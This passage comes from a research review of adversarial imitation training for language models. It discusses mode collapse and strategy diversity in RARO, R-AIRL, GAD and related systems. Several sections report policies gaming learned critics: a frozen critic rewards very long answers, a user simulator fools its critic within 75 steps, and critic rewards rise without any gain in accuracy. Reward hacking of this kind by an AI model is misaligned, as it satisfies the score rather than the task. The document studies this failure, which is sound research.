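Caccia and colleagues then lowered the maximum-likelihood model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. At temperature α, the probability of each token becomes

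p_α(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/α)

If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. On the oracle test, the maximum-likelihood model's score improved to 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and to 4.58 at 0.001. At 0.001, the model had collapsed completely and wrote the same sequence every time, yet it scored better than every GAN.

Their solution was a temperature sweep, in which they sampled each model at many temperatures, measured quality and diversity at each one, and compared the resulting curves. For any level of diversity that the GANs trained by reinforcement learning reached, there was a temperature at which the maximum-likelihood model matched that diversity and produced better text. This was true on both artificial data and news sentences.

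On news sentences, LeakGAN scored 0.27 for quality, measured by how many of its short word sequences also occur in real text, and 0.51 for repetition among its sentences. At a temperature of 0.8, the maximum-likelihood model was better on both, with 0.32 for quality and 0.41 for repetition. TextGAN scored 0.96 for repetition, so its sentences were nearly all alike.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN from the best features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations, six times as many as they tried for the maximum-likelihood model. The best GANs had long maximum-likelihood training followed by adversarial training at a very low learning rate, so they probably stayed close to the maximum-likelihood models they started from.

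#### Why a comparison today needs the same design

Researchers who sample each reasoning model at only one temperature could mistake a difference in randomness for a difference in what the models have learned. The following made-up figures show how sampling at several temperatures would help. The last column is the average number of strategies among four correct solutions.

| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Strategies |
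|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 1.0 | 70% | 1.5 |
| SFT | 1.0 | 60% | 2.0 |
| SFT | 0.7 | 70% | 1.8 |

From the first two rows alone, adversarial training seems to raise accuracy but reduce diversity somewhat. In the third row, the SFT model reaches the same accuracy and loses less diversity. If the SFT model had instead fallen to 1.2 strategies at 70% accuracy, the adversarially trained model would have been the better choice, even though it used fewer strategies at the standard temperature.

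Raising the temperature can also show whether a lost strategy is easy to recover. Suppose the first token determines the strategy, and training has reduced the share of solutions that use induction from 20% to 0.1%. Restoring it to 20% would take a temperature of about 5. But that temperature would apply to every other token in the solution too, and the sentences in Caccia and colleagues' examples were already becoming incoherent at 2. Changing the temperature may therefore reverse a small loss of diversity, but usually not a near-total one.

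Raising the temperature during training, which LeakGAN's developers had suggested as a way to get more diverse text, may not help either. Caccia and colleagues argued that the model would adapt to the higher temperature and become less random at the normal one. They trained 30 GANs at different temperatures, and the results matched their prediction.

#### Starting without maximum-likelihood training

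Most text GANs began with maximum-likelihood training because adversarial training from random weights barely worked. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) successfully trained one without this step. Their critic gave a reward after every word, and they used large batches and regularised the critic to keep it from memorising the data. They repeated the training with 50 random seeds, and no run collapsed.

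The resulting model, ScratchGAN, did slightly better than a maximum-likelihood model on a comparison of sentence embeddings, which measures quality and diversity together. But the maximum-likelihood samples were more diverse on another test, in which a new language model was trained on each system's output and scored on how well it predicted real text.

ScratchGAN itself was also much worse than the maximum-likelihood model at predicting real sentences. Its perplexity was 154, compared with 42, so on average it gave each real word less than a third of the probability that the other model did. This could be because it failed to learn some kinds of sentence, learned poor grammar, or both. Perplexity also favours maximum-likelihood models because they are trained directly to predict real sentences.

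Two remedies for unstable training made little difference: training against past versions of the critic and generator, and using several critics and generators. Updating the critic five times for every generator update did not work either. Larger batches helped the most, probably because they made each update less noisy.

### What carries over to reasoning models

Text GANs that began with maximum-likelihood training are a closer match to reasoning models than image generators are, because reasoning models are also pretrained. Caccia and colleagues saw the text generator's entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. They left open whether adversarial training had changed what the generator could write or had only made it less random.

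Those generators were far less capable than current language models. The news data set that both groups used contained about 300,000 sentences and a vocabulary of 5,700 words. A small model that has barely learned to write grammatical sentences can score well with the critic by keeping to a few safe phrases. A modern model can already write fluently in many ways, so it doesn't have to rely on safe phrases as much.

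None of these systems penalized drift from a frozen reference policy. Some text GANs alternated adversarial updates with maximum-likelihood ones, which would have anchored the model in a similar way and may have preserved rare kinds of sentence better than a penalty would. The missing penalty is probably not a major difference from recent reasoning work, where the penalty coefficient is often too small to preserve the mix of strategies.

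The earlier experiments differ more from language model reasoning in how they measured success. Researchers scored the pictures and sentences, and the critic saw everything they scored, whereas a reasoning critic may see only the final answer. The text experiments also measured repeated phrases and similar sentences, so even their clearest losses of diversity could reflect only less varied wording. The robot experiments identified distinct behaviours, but the policies that collapsed were either small networks trained from demonstrations of different tasks or Gaussian policies that could hardly represent a choice between behaviours.

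## Experiments on reasoning models trained against learned critics

A search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that counts a reasoning model's strategies before and after adversarial imitation. Researchers are studying the loss of diversity in RLVR, for example in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) and *ROAM-GRPO* (2026), which tries to increase the variety of a model's methods rather than of its wording. For models trained against a critic that keeps learning, the published evidence consists of accuracy results, reward curves and one measurement of token entropy. It comes mainly from four systems, of which RARO is the closest to pure imitation.

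### RARO: a critic that compares answers

In RARO, one language model plays both roles. It writes solutions when prompted as the policy and compares answers when prompted as the critic. With the settings that Cai and colleagues used for mathematics, a training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each question, each consisting of a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. The critic receives the question, one of the policy's answers and the expert's answer. It reasons in writing, then either picks one answer or declares a tie.
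3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the critic picks the expert's.
4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's. Half of its comparisons come from the replay buffer of past answers.
5. A GRPO update adjusts the shared model using both sets of rewards.

Cai and colleagues added a tie option because when the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the critic can only guess which is which, and random verdicts make the reward noisy. A tie earns the critic a reward of 0.55, so its best strategy is to declare one unless it is at least 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

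On mathematics problems, the critic is prompted to say which answer is correct, so it mostly judges whether the final answer is right. In one published example, it evaluates a double integral itself before choosing. When the policy's final answer matches the expert's, the critic has no basis for preferring either, so a correct solution should normally tie regardless of the strategy that produced it.

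Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters as the policies. In Countdown, the solver combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The poetry task used about 40,000 published poems as the expert work, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the published one.

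| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | no checker |

RARO nearly matched RLVR on Countdown but was about nine points behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. RARO's accuracy rose when the critic chose among several sampled answers, so at least the final answers still varied across samples.

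Strategies in reasoning traces cannot be compared between the SFT model and RARO, because the SFT model learned to give the expert's answer directly, without a trace. Its accuracy on Countdown stayed at 40.7% however many tokens it could use, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. Cai and colleagues also trained a model on expert answers with reasoning that the starting model had added. That model does write traces, but it solved only 12.5% of the Countdown puzzles.

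The RARO model solves Countdown puzzles by trying one expression after another and checking each result. In one published trace, it finds the solution, 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)), on its 20th attempt, and four of the 20 attempts repeat earlier ones. Cai and colleagues found no such search in the SFT model. Training clearly encouraged this behaviour, but all 20 attempts use one strategy, trial and error. The trace doesn't show whether the model still uses other strategies, such as working backwards from 24.

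### What happened without the replay buffer

The most suggestive evidence about variety comes from an experiment in which Cai and colleagues removed one component of RARO at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Component removed | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | The critic settled at about 70% ties |
| Shared model for policy and critic | 39.4% | Not described |
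| Tie option | 38.6% | Not described |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied widely |
| Critic's written reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| Replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward oscillated, then it declared only ties |

Without the buffer, the critic's reward oscillated severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues infer that the critic forgot patterns it had learned to reject, so the policy cycled through a fixed set of patterns that each fooled the critic for a while.

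RARO's rewards make this plausible. A correct answer normally ties and earns 0.6, while a wrong answer that the critic prefers to the expert's earns 1. A wrong answer that wins more than 60% of its comparisons therefore earns more on average than a correct one. Once the critic learns to reject that answer, the policy has to find another. A critic without a buffer may later accept the first one again.

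However, the evidence for cycling is a reward curve, and other processes could produce the same curve. Two players can circle an equilibrium even if neither forgets anything, as when one adjusts x to minimize xy and the other adjusts y to maximize it. Sharing one model between the policy and the critic could also cause oscillations, because every update that improves the policy also changes the critic. Confirming mode cycling would require samples from checkpoints on either side of an oscillation.

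The patterns may also have little to do with reasoning strategies. Cai and colleagues use "strategies" to mean ways to win the critic's approval. On DeepMath the critic receives only final answers, so each pattern must be visible in those answers. A pattern could be a habit of giving answers in an impressive-looking form, for example, and a policy could switch between such habits without changing its reasoning.

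The fall in accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4% doesn't settle the matter either. Cai and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation score, which for this run probably preceded the breakdown. If so, 35.4% is the accuracy the policy had reached by then, not a measure of how it behaved while the rewards oscillated. The standard deviation of about 1.9 points covers only the choice of test problems, not differences between training runs.

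In the full system, the critic labeled about 70% of comparisons as ties after about 150 steps. The policy solved only 41% of the test problems, so many of those ties probably involved wrong answers. Such ties weaken the reward for correctness, but they rarely stop learning. If each answer had an independent 70% chance of a tie, only 0.3% of groups of 16 would consist entirely of ties. But ties probably cluster on easy questions where most answers are correct. A model is also most likely to have several working strategies on those questions, and the critic would hardly affect the balance between them.

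In the two runs where the critic came to declare only ties, the rewards could no longer restore any lost variety.

Falling accuracy alone is weak evidence of a problem with the critic. On Countdown, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse than the one with 1.5 billion, and its accuracy rose early in training and then declined. The same happened under RLVR, which uses an exact checker. Cai and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the probabilities computed in training and those used to generate text.

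### Oscillation in poetry

Rewards were steady for Countdown and DeepMath but oscillated for poetry, even with the replay buffer. The 7-billion-parameter model's validation reward also oscillated, although it rose overall.

The critic's task is different in poetry because it receives the whole poem. The policy's poem is almost never identical to the expert's, so the critic can almost always find a difference to judge by. The poetry critic also earned only 0.5 for a tie, no more than for a random guess, so it had less incentive to declare one. Both differences probably made its verdicts more decisive and more changeable.

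Cai and colleagues say the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. They leave open whether the oscillation reflects several equally good styles of poetry or an instability that harms the results. If the policy moves between styles as the critic's preferences change, this would be mode cycling, but the oscillation could also come from changes in quality within one style.

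Selecting the best checkpoint can also make the released model look collapsed. If a policy alternates between two styles during training, the selected checkpoint will come from a period when it used the style that the validation judge scores higher.

The 25% win rate does not measure narrowing, because GPT-5 compared one poem at a time with the expert's. A policy that wrote every poem in the same voice could earn the same score as a varied one. Testing for narrowing would require generating several poems for each prompt and counting how often they share features that the prompt doesn't specify. For example, a suitcase in every poem about a departing father would suggest narrowing. A shared lack of rhyme would not, because the published prompts ask for free verse.

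### R-AIRL: labels based on the answer

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar let the critic read the whole reasoning trace. This exposes it to differences of strategy, but also to differences of style. To keep the critic from judging by style, their system, R-AIRL, does not simply label traces as the expert's or the policy's:

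- **Positive examples** are the expert's traces, plus any policy traces that reach the same final answer as the expert's.
- **Negative examples** are policy traces that reach a different answer, plus expert traces with deliberate errors.

In school mathematics problems, the errors are simple changes, such as a plus turned into a minus or a slightly altered number. For medical and general science questions, a language model writes a plausible argument for each wrong option. Because both classes contain text in both styles, the critic has to rely more on the reasoning.

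Fanconi and colleagues tested the effect of these labels on a 3-billion-parameter model. The trained policy solved 31% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K when the labels did not depend on the answer, and 56% when they depended on answer agreement. Adding corrupted traces barely changed accuracy, but it made the critic's rewards track correctness more closely and format less.

#### A side effect of the labels

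These labels also change what the critic rewards. In ordinary adversarial imitation, an optimal critic lowers its score for a strategy that the policy overuses. In R-AIRL, correct solutions by pairing and by induction are both positive examples, so an ideal critic would score both as almost certainly positive, however often the policy used each one. The labels therefore remove the pressure to restore neglected strategies, as well as discouraging the critic from judging style. This consequence follows from how Fanconi and colleagues build the two sets of examples, though they do not discuss it.

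With an ideal critic, R-AIRL would thus behave much like RLVR with the expert's final answer as the answer key. But the real critic makes errors, and R-AIRL keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward between correct solutions. If the critic scores one strategy slightly higher, training could still narrow the policy.

#### Sparse, interval and dense rewards

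Fanconi and colleagues compared three ways to score a trace. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version every 15th token, and the dense version every token. The reward for a scored token is the log-odds of the critic's estimate, and unscored tokens take the score of the next scored token. Because the average over the whole trace determines the update, even the dense version does not reward individual steps separately.

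The experiments involved training three language models on each of three data sets: GSM8K, medical exam questions and MMLU-Pro, a broad test with many science questions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, followed by a count over all nine combinations of model and data set.

| | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
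| Qwen3, 4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Combinations better than SFT | | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

R-AIRL's gains over SFT were large on GSM8K but at most 2.5 points on the other two datasets, where the confidence intervals were about ±2 points. Training with an external answer checker did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

Fanconi and colleagues write that dense rewards are "more prone to adversarial mode collapse". This is the most direct statement about collapse in the work on reasoning, but they report no measurement of it. Their appendix gives accuracy, the learned reward, the critic's accuracy and how well the critic's scores distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones. It does not include entropy figures, a count of distinct outputs or a comparison of strategies.

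The fall to 38.4% for Qwen2.5 with dense rewards best fits their description. A policy could score this badly because it had settled on one faulty pattern, or because it had learned from noisy rewards without becoming narrower. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability of dense rewards to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which fits the second explanation. Choosing the best of 16 samples by the critic's score raised this policy's accuracy to 55.7%, so it had not collapsed to a single output, but it could still have been using one strategy, sometimes correctly and sometimes not.

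Rewards also rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, mostly under denser scoring. This shows that the policy had learned to get higher scores from the critic without solving more problems. It may have found one reliable way to do this or many.

To stabilise training, R-AIRL keeps the 50 most recent batches in its replay buffer, updates the critic three times for each policy update and limits how extreme a reward can be. In a test on a smaller model, accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% when the limit was changed or removed, with no clear pattern. Fanconi and colleagues did not publish a run without the buffer, so of the two methods, only RARO has an experiment that bears on forgetting.

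The test problems would have made a loss of strategies hard to detect in any case. The clearest results are on GSM8K, whose problems rarely allow several approaches. Fanconi and colleagues also tested Qwen3 on much harder problems from the AIME competitions, but every version scored below 5%, which would leave very few correct solutions to sort by strategy.

### Generative Adversarial Reasoner: a critic combined with an answer key

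Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, trained a policy with two rewards at once. They cut each reasoning trace into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and the critic judges whether each slice is sound. The policy's reward is

reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + share of slices judged sound

A wrong answer whose slices all pass earns the same reward as a correct answer whose slices all fail. The answer key therefore limits the critic's influence but cannot override it. It could if the two scores were multiplied, as Damani and colleagues do.

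The critic also has two goals. The first, the original GAN objective, rewards it for distinguishing the policy's slices from slices of reference traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The second rewards it for approving slices from solutions that reach the correct answer and rejecting the rest. Only the first goal is a form of imitation. It could restore a strategy the policy neglects, because slices typical of an overused strategy would come mostly from the policy, and the critic would rate them as less like the reference.

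That effect may have been small in this experiment. The policies were versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so their reasoning was much like the reference traces from the start. The critic had fewer differences to correct than it would have with traces written by human experts.

The method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.0% to 61.3%, compared with 56.3% for standard reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the critic's training.

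| Critic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard reinforcement learning) | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Fixed after initial training | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Keeps learning, correctness goal only | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Keeps learning, imitation goal only | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Keeps learning, both goals | 61.3% | 44.3% |

#### The entropy measurement

Of the four groups, only Liu and colleagues published a measurement related to diversity. They report that average entropy went from 5.27% in the starting model to 5.20% after training, and conclude that the policy improved without entropy collapse.

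Liu and colleagues also measured entropy separately at tokens where the model had some uncertainty. On problems it solved, the trained model had lower overall entropy than the starting model but higher entropy at these uncertain tokens, so it must have been uncertain at a smaller share of tokens. They interpret this as a policy that is decisive about routine steps but still explores at important decisions.

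This interpretation is possible, but the figures do not establish it. The analysis did not distinguish uncertain tokens where strategies diverge, such as the first words of a proof by induction, from those where the model chose between synonyms. The earlier example of two policies showed that a policy with fewer strategies can have higher token entropy.

There is also no entropy figure for the model trained by standard reinforcement learning, so the stable entropy cannot be credited to the critic. Training lasted only 400 steps at a low learning rate, which may have been too short to reduce entropy much under either method. The stable entropy does count against a severe collapse in the model's randomness, which would have clearly lowered the average entropy.

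#### Copying another model's style

A second experiment shows that a critic can strongly change how a model reasons. Liu and colleagues trained a critic to distinguish traces by Google's Gemini from traces by DeepSeek-R1, then used it to train a policy that never received a Gemini trace. The critic scored only the first three slices of each solution, and the policy received no reward for its final answer.

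Ten students from three institutions, all familiar with both styles, then compared 200 slices from the policy with slices from Gemini. They told the two apart 82.3% of the time before the policy was trained and 55.9% of the time afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Signals from a critic were thus enough to make the policy's reasoning resemble Gemini's.

This test has the same weakness as a critic that judges one output at a time. A policy that used the same Gemini-like opening for every problem could pass, since no judge had to compare many of its solutions with one another. To test for variety, the judges would need to compare groups of the policy's solutions to one problem with groups of Gemini's.

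The three-slice version would be a good place to look for narrowing because its critic reads only the opening, which concentrates the reward on the part where a solver often chooses a strategy. In a separate test on mathematics without an answer reward, this version reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours for standard reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues did not report how varied its openings were.

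### Adversarial process reward models: learning to make errors

Juneja and colleagues use an adversarial game for a different purpose. They train a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones and a critic to detect the errors. The generator earns 1 for an error that fools the critic, 0 for an error the critic catches and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the new step is wrong, using tests such as algebraic equivalence and consistency of units.

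The game produces a critic, not a policy that solves problems. When four models used the critic to check their steps, their average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 3.4 points higher than with the best critic trained by other means. Mode collapse would mean that the generator kept making the same few kinds of error.

Juneja and colleagues show how the generator's errors changed on one problem about a die. At step 500, the generator miscounted the odd faces. At step 1,000, it misread the rule for changing the numbers. By step 3,000, it averaged two probabilities that should have had different weights. The errors became harder to detect, but one example per checkpoint is not enough to tell whether the generator added new kinds of error or replaced the old ones. Replacing them would resemble mode cycling. The critic trained on errors from both past and current generators, so it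 could still detect old errors even if the generator no longer made them.

The critic's mistakes give a better hint about missing modes. The critic often failed to notice when a solution applied a theorem whose conditions did not hold. One solution, for example, used the alternating series test on a series whose signs did not alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator had trouble producing this kind of error, perhaps because the model was too small. If so, the generator's range had a gap, but the gap might have existed before adversarial training.

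The rules for accepting an error also limit variety. The new step must be between half and twice as long as the original and close to it in wording and meaning. Under these rules, a generator can alter a number or a condition, but it can hardly replace the whole approach. We would therefore learn little about strategies by counting its errors, even if there were many.

In a further experiment, Juneja and colleagues used the critic as a reward to train a 12-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They report only its accuracy, which rose from 76.8% to 86.8% on a standard test, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on final answers. This experiment bears more directly on reasoning strategies because the trained model solves problems and the critic judges its steps. If the critic stayed fixed during training, it could not lower its scores for an overused strategy,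 and a lasting preference for one kind of step could narrow the model's range of strategies.

### Where a strategy count would be most informative

The four systems put different pressures on reasoning strategies, so the same number of strategies would mean different things in each. The third column of this table is inferred from how each critic is trained.

| System | What the critic judges | Would an accurate critic lower the reward for an overused strategy? | Published evidence on variety |
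|---|---|---|---|
| RARO on mathematics | Two final answers | No | Reward curves |
| RARO on poetry | Two whole poems | Yes, for an overused style | Reward curves |
| R-AIRL | A whole trace | No | None |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | One slice of a trace | Partly | Token entropy |
| Adversarial process reward model | One step | No, since it judges only correctness | Examples of errors |

Of these experiments, the ablation by Liu and colleagues best isolates the effect of imitation. Two of their policies trained with a critic that kept learning and rewarded correctness, and differed only in whether the critic also rewarded imitation. A researcher could collect the same number of correct solutions from each policy and count the distinct strategies. If the policy trained to imitate used fewer, the pressure to resemble DeepSeek-R1 would be the likely cause. Olympiad problems would suit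 this test better than GSM8K because more of them allow several approaches.

Countdown would allow an easier test of RARO, because the final answer shows how the numbers combine. With 2, 3, 4 and 12, for example, both 12 × 2 × (4 − 3) and (2 + 4) × 12 ÷ 3 make 24. A program could check each answer, treat simple reorderings as the same and count the distinct solutions. This works even for the SFT model, which writes no trace. The starting model solves only 2% of the puzzles, so getting four correct answers to a typical puzzle would take about 200 samples.

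Cai and colleagues trained the SFT, RLVR and RARO models from the same starting point on the same puzzles, so the models can be compared directly. The Countdown critic is prompted only to identify the correct expression, so it should not favour one valid solution over another. If RARO and RLVR lost the same number of solutions, the cause would probably be something they share, such as the GRPO updates. If RARO lost more, the cause could be the critic or the longer training, because RARO needs more steps than RLVR to reach a similar accuracy. Comparing the two after the same number of steps, and again at the same accuracy, would help separate these explanations.

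## Experiments on chat, general text and music

Researchers have also trained models against learned critics to chat, play the part of a user and accompany live music. Several of these studies measured the diversity of words or chords, but not of ways to solve a problem. The clearest result comes from the music study, where reinforcement learning with a fixed reward made the model's output much less varied. Adding a critic restored about two-thirds of the lost variety on the main test set, but the output was still less varied than that of a model with only supervised training.

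### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only the text it generates, so the student cannot learn from the teacher's probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic instead. In its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the student is the policy and the teacher is the expert.

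The critic starts as a copy of the student with an extra output, which gives each answer a score D. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, by lowering

loss = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's score is 2 points higher. GRPO then trains the student on eight of its own answers to each prompt, with D as the reward.

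The training data were 200,000 chat prompts, each with one answer from GPT-5-Chat. Training began with one warm-up pass through the data, in which the student learned by SFT and the critic learned to tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Two adversarial passes followed. Skipping either half of the warm-up lowered the score of a student with 7 billion parameters, from 50.8 to 49.7 without the student's half and to 49.0 without the critic's. SFT alone scored 49.2.

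GPT-4o produced these scores by comparing each answer with one it had written itself. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter student on held-out chat prompts and on Dolly, a set of instructions from another source.

| | Chat score | Chat answer length, in tokens | Dolly score | Dolly answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
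| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Student after SFT | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

GAD produced the best student on both sets, but the student's answers were longer than the teacher's, by a third on chat and by 77% on Dolly. An optimal critic would easily detect and penalise this difference, so training must have stopped well short of the theoretical optimum, where the student matches the teacher exactly. GPT-4o may score answers higher for being longer, which would inflate GAD's results.

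Ye and colleagues also measured how many short word sequences (n-grams) the student's answers shared with the teacher's. The SFT student shared more than the GAD student, even though GPT-4o scored it lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that SFT memorises local patterns of wording while GAD learns the teacher's overall style.

Answer length could explain part of this result. The overlap score, F1, is twice the number of shared sequences divided by the total number in both answers. If each student shared 100 two-token sequences with a typical teacher answer, the SFT student would score about 0.31 and the GAD student about 0.26, because the GAD student's answers are longer.

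Overlap with the teacher does not measure diversity. A student could have a low overlap whether it answered each prompt in many different ways or gave the same answer every time in words the teacher never used.

### A student with room for only one mode

Ye and colleagues compare supervised and adversarial training in a toy test. The teacher chooses among the numbers 0 to 9, and its probabilities form several peaks. The student is a single bell curve. After supervised training, the student spreads its probability over all the numbers. After adversarial training, it concentrates on the peaks it can reach. Ye and colleagues call this mode-seeking and suggest that it makes distillation more effective.

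The student in this test was a single bell curve, which cannot represent two separate peaks. Like the earlier comparisons of forward and reverse KL, the test shows which mistake each method makes when the model is too simple. A language model can avoid both mistakes by putting half its probability on each of two strategies.

In language models, as in the toy test, the adversarial student learns only from its own samples, so it cannot recover a mode it never produces. GAD's warm-up probably helps, because SFT on the teacher's answers gives the student some chance of producing each common kind of answer before the adversarial stage begins.

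### How models exploit a frozen critic

Ye and colleagues also trained a critic on the answers of a student that had finished its warm-up, then froze the critic and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit the critic with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. When the critic kept learning, they saw no such breakdown throughout training.

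Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) saw a similar failure even sooner in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They were training a model to play the user in conversations, so that developers could test AI assistants with it. A critic judged whether the user's messages came from a real person. When the critic was frozen, the model earned the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues describe this as converging on a "narrow set of behaviors" that fools one particular critic.

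To fix this, they retrained the critic every 25 steps. Half of its training conversations came from the latest 25 steps and half from all earlier ones. The final model, UserLM-2.0, produced conversations that both followed the user's instructions and passed as natural 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. But these tests score each conversation separately, so a model that played the same kind of user every time could still do well.

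Gul and colleagues showed the critic only the user's messages. When it also received the assistant's replies, it could identify every simulated conversation from the assistant's style, which had nothing to do with the user. They also converted the critic's estimate into a reward of 1 if it was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A conversation scored just above 0.5 therefore earns the same naturalness reward as the highest-scoring one, which should reduce the pressure to concentrate on one kind of conversation.

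### Keeping old answers in the critic's training

Ma and colleagues at Meta tested a way to reduce forgetting in GAD, where the critic can lose what it learned earlier even though it keeps training. Their critic trains on 256 comparisons at each step, half of them from a pool of 4,096 recent ones. Each comparison in the pool contains the prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's old answer. The old answers replace new ones, so the critic does no more training than in ordinary GAD. The student still learns only from its new answers.

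Ma and colleagues tested the method on two students, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Three language models judged the answers on four sets of prompts. The pool improved on ordinary GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, and the average gain for each student and judge was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. The combinations share prompts and students, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. They also repeated the training with three random seeds per student.

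To see whether the critic had become more stable, they measured how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest answer, just before each of 748 updates.

| Critic's accuracy in one training run | Ordinary GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over training | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest value | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Number of times below 50% | 6 | 1 |

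Accuracy below 50% means the critic rated the student's answers higher than the teacher's more often than not. This could happen when the student finds a new kind of answer that the critic has not yet learned to reject, as in mode cycling, but it could equally happen after one poor update of the critic. The fall from six dips to one fits the idea that old answers prevent forgetting, but it comes from a single run, and even six dips in 748 measurements is a small number.

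The critic's average accuracy is a better indicator of the distance from the optimum. The critic would be right half the time if the student's answers had become indistinguishable from the teacher's, but it was right about 90% of the time. Some of that accuracy could come from memorising particular teacher answers, since training passes through the data more than once, but the students' answers were probably still easy to recognise.

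None of these measurements shows whether the pool made the students' answers more varied. In the quality tests, each student chose the most probable token at every step, so it gave only one answer to each prompt. Two students could do equally well even if one was able to produce many different answers and the other only one.

The pool also holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, or 2% of the adversarial stage. If a student dropped one style of answer and returned to it 100 steps later, the pool would no longer contain the earlier examples. RARO's buffer, which keeps all past answers, is better suited to such slow cycles.

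### When a critic's scores say little about the answers

A critic's task is to score the teacher's answers above the student's. It can become very good at this while giving all of the student's answers nearly the same score, which leaves the student without a useful reward. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) found this in GAD, where the spread of scores was below 0.15 in about 8.5% of prompt groups and below 0.25 in about 15%. These shares stayed roughly constant throughout training.

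GRPO worsens this problem by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences within these groups. If those differences reflect a slight preference for one style or strategy, training will amplify that preference. If they are random, they add noise to the mix of strategies.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GAD on competition mathematics, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student. The student answered without an extended reasoning trace.

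| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| GAD | 27.5% |
| Teacher gives each answer one overall score | 62.5% |
| Teacher writes a list of criteria, then checks each answer against it | 65.0% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the student started so far from the teacher that the critic could easily tell them apart, and that its scores therefore hardly distinguished the student's better attempts from its worse ones. If so, GAD would have put little consistent pressure on the student to narrow or widen its range of strategies, and a strategy count from this experiment would be weak evidence about what a more effective critic does.

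Their own method, in the last row of the table, is not strictly adversarial imitation, since the teacher judges the answers and no critic is trained. But one of their tests is relevant to reasoning strategies. They normally gave the teacher four of its own solutions to each problem when it wrote the criteria. With only one solution, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 47.1%. Hong and colleagues had warned that criteria based on a single solution may include choices specific to that solution and penalise other valid methods. In one of their examples, two of the four solutions used induction and two used direct computation, which showed that neither method was required.

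GAD's critic compares the student's answer with only one teacher answer per prompt, so it may learn to score answers to that problem higher when they use the teacher's method. Using several teacher answers per prompt would make it easier for the critic to learn to score other methods well too.

### Imitation that made text more varied

Two studies of text found that methods related to adversarial imitation produced more variety than supervised training did. These methods differ from GAD in how the model learns.

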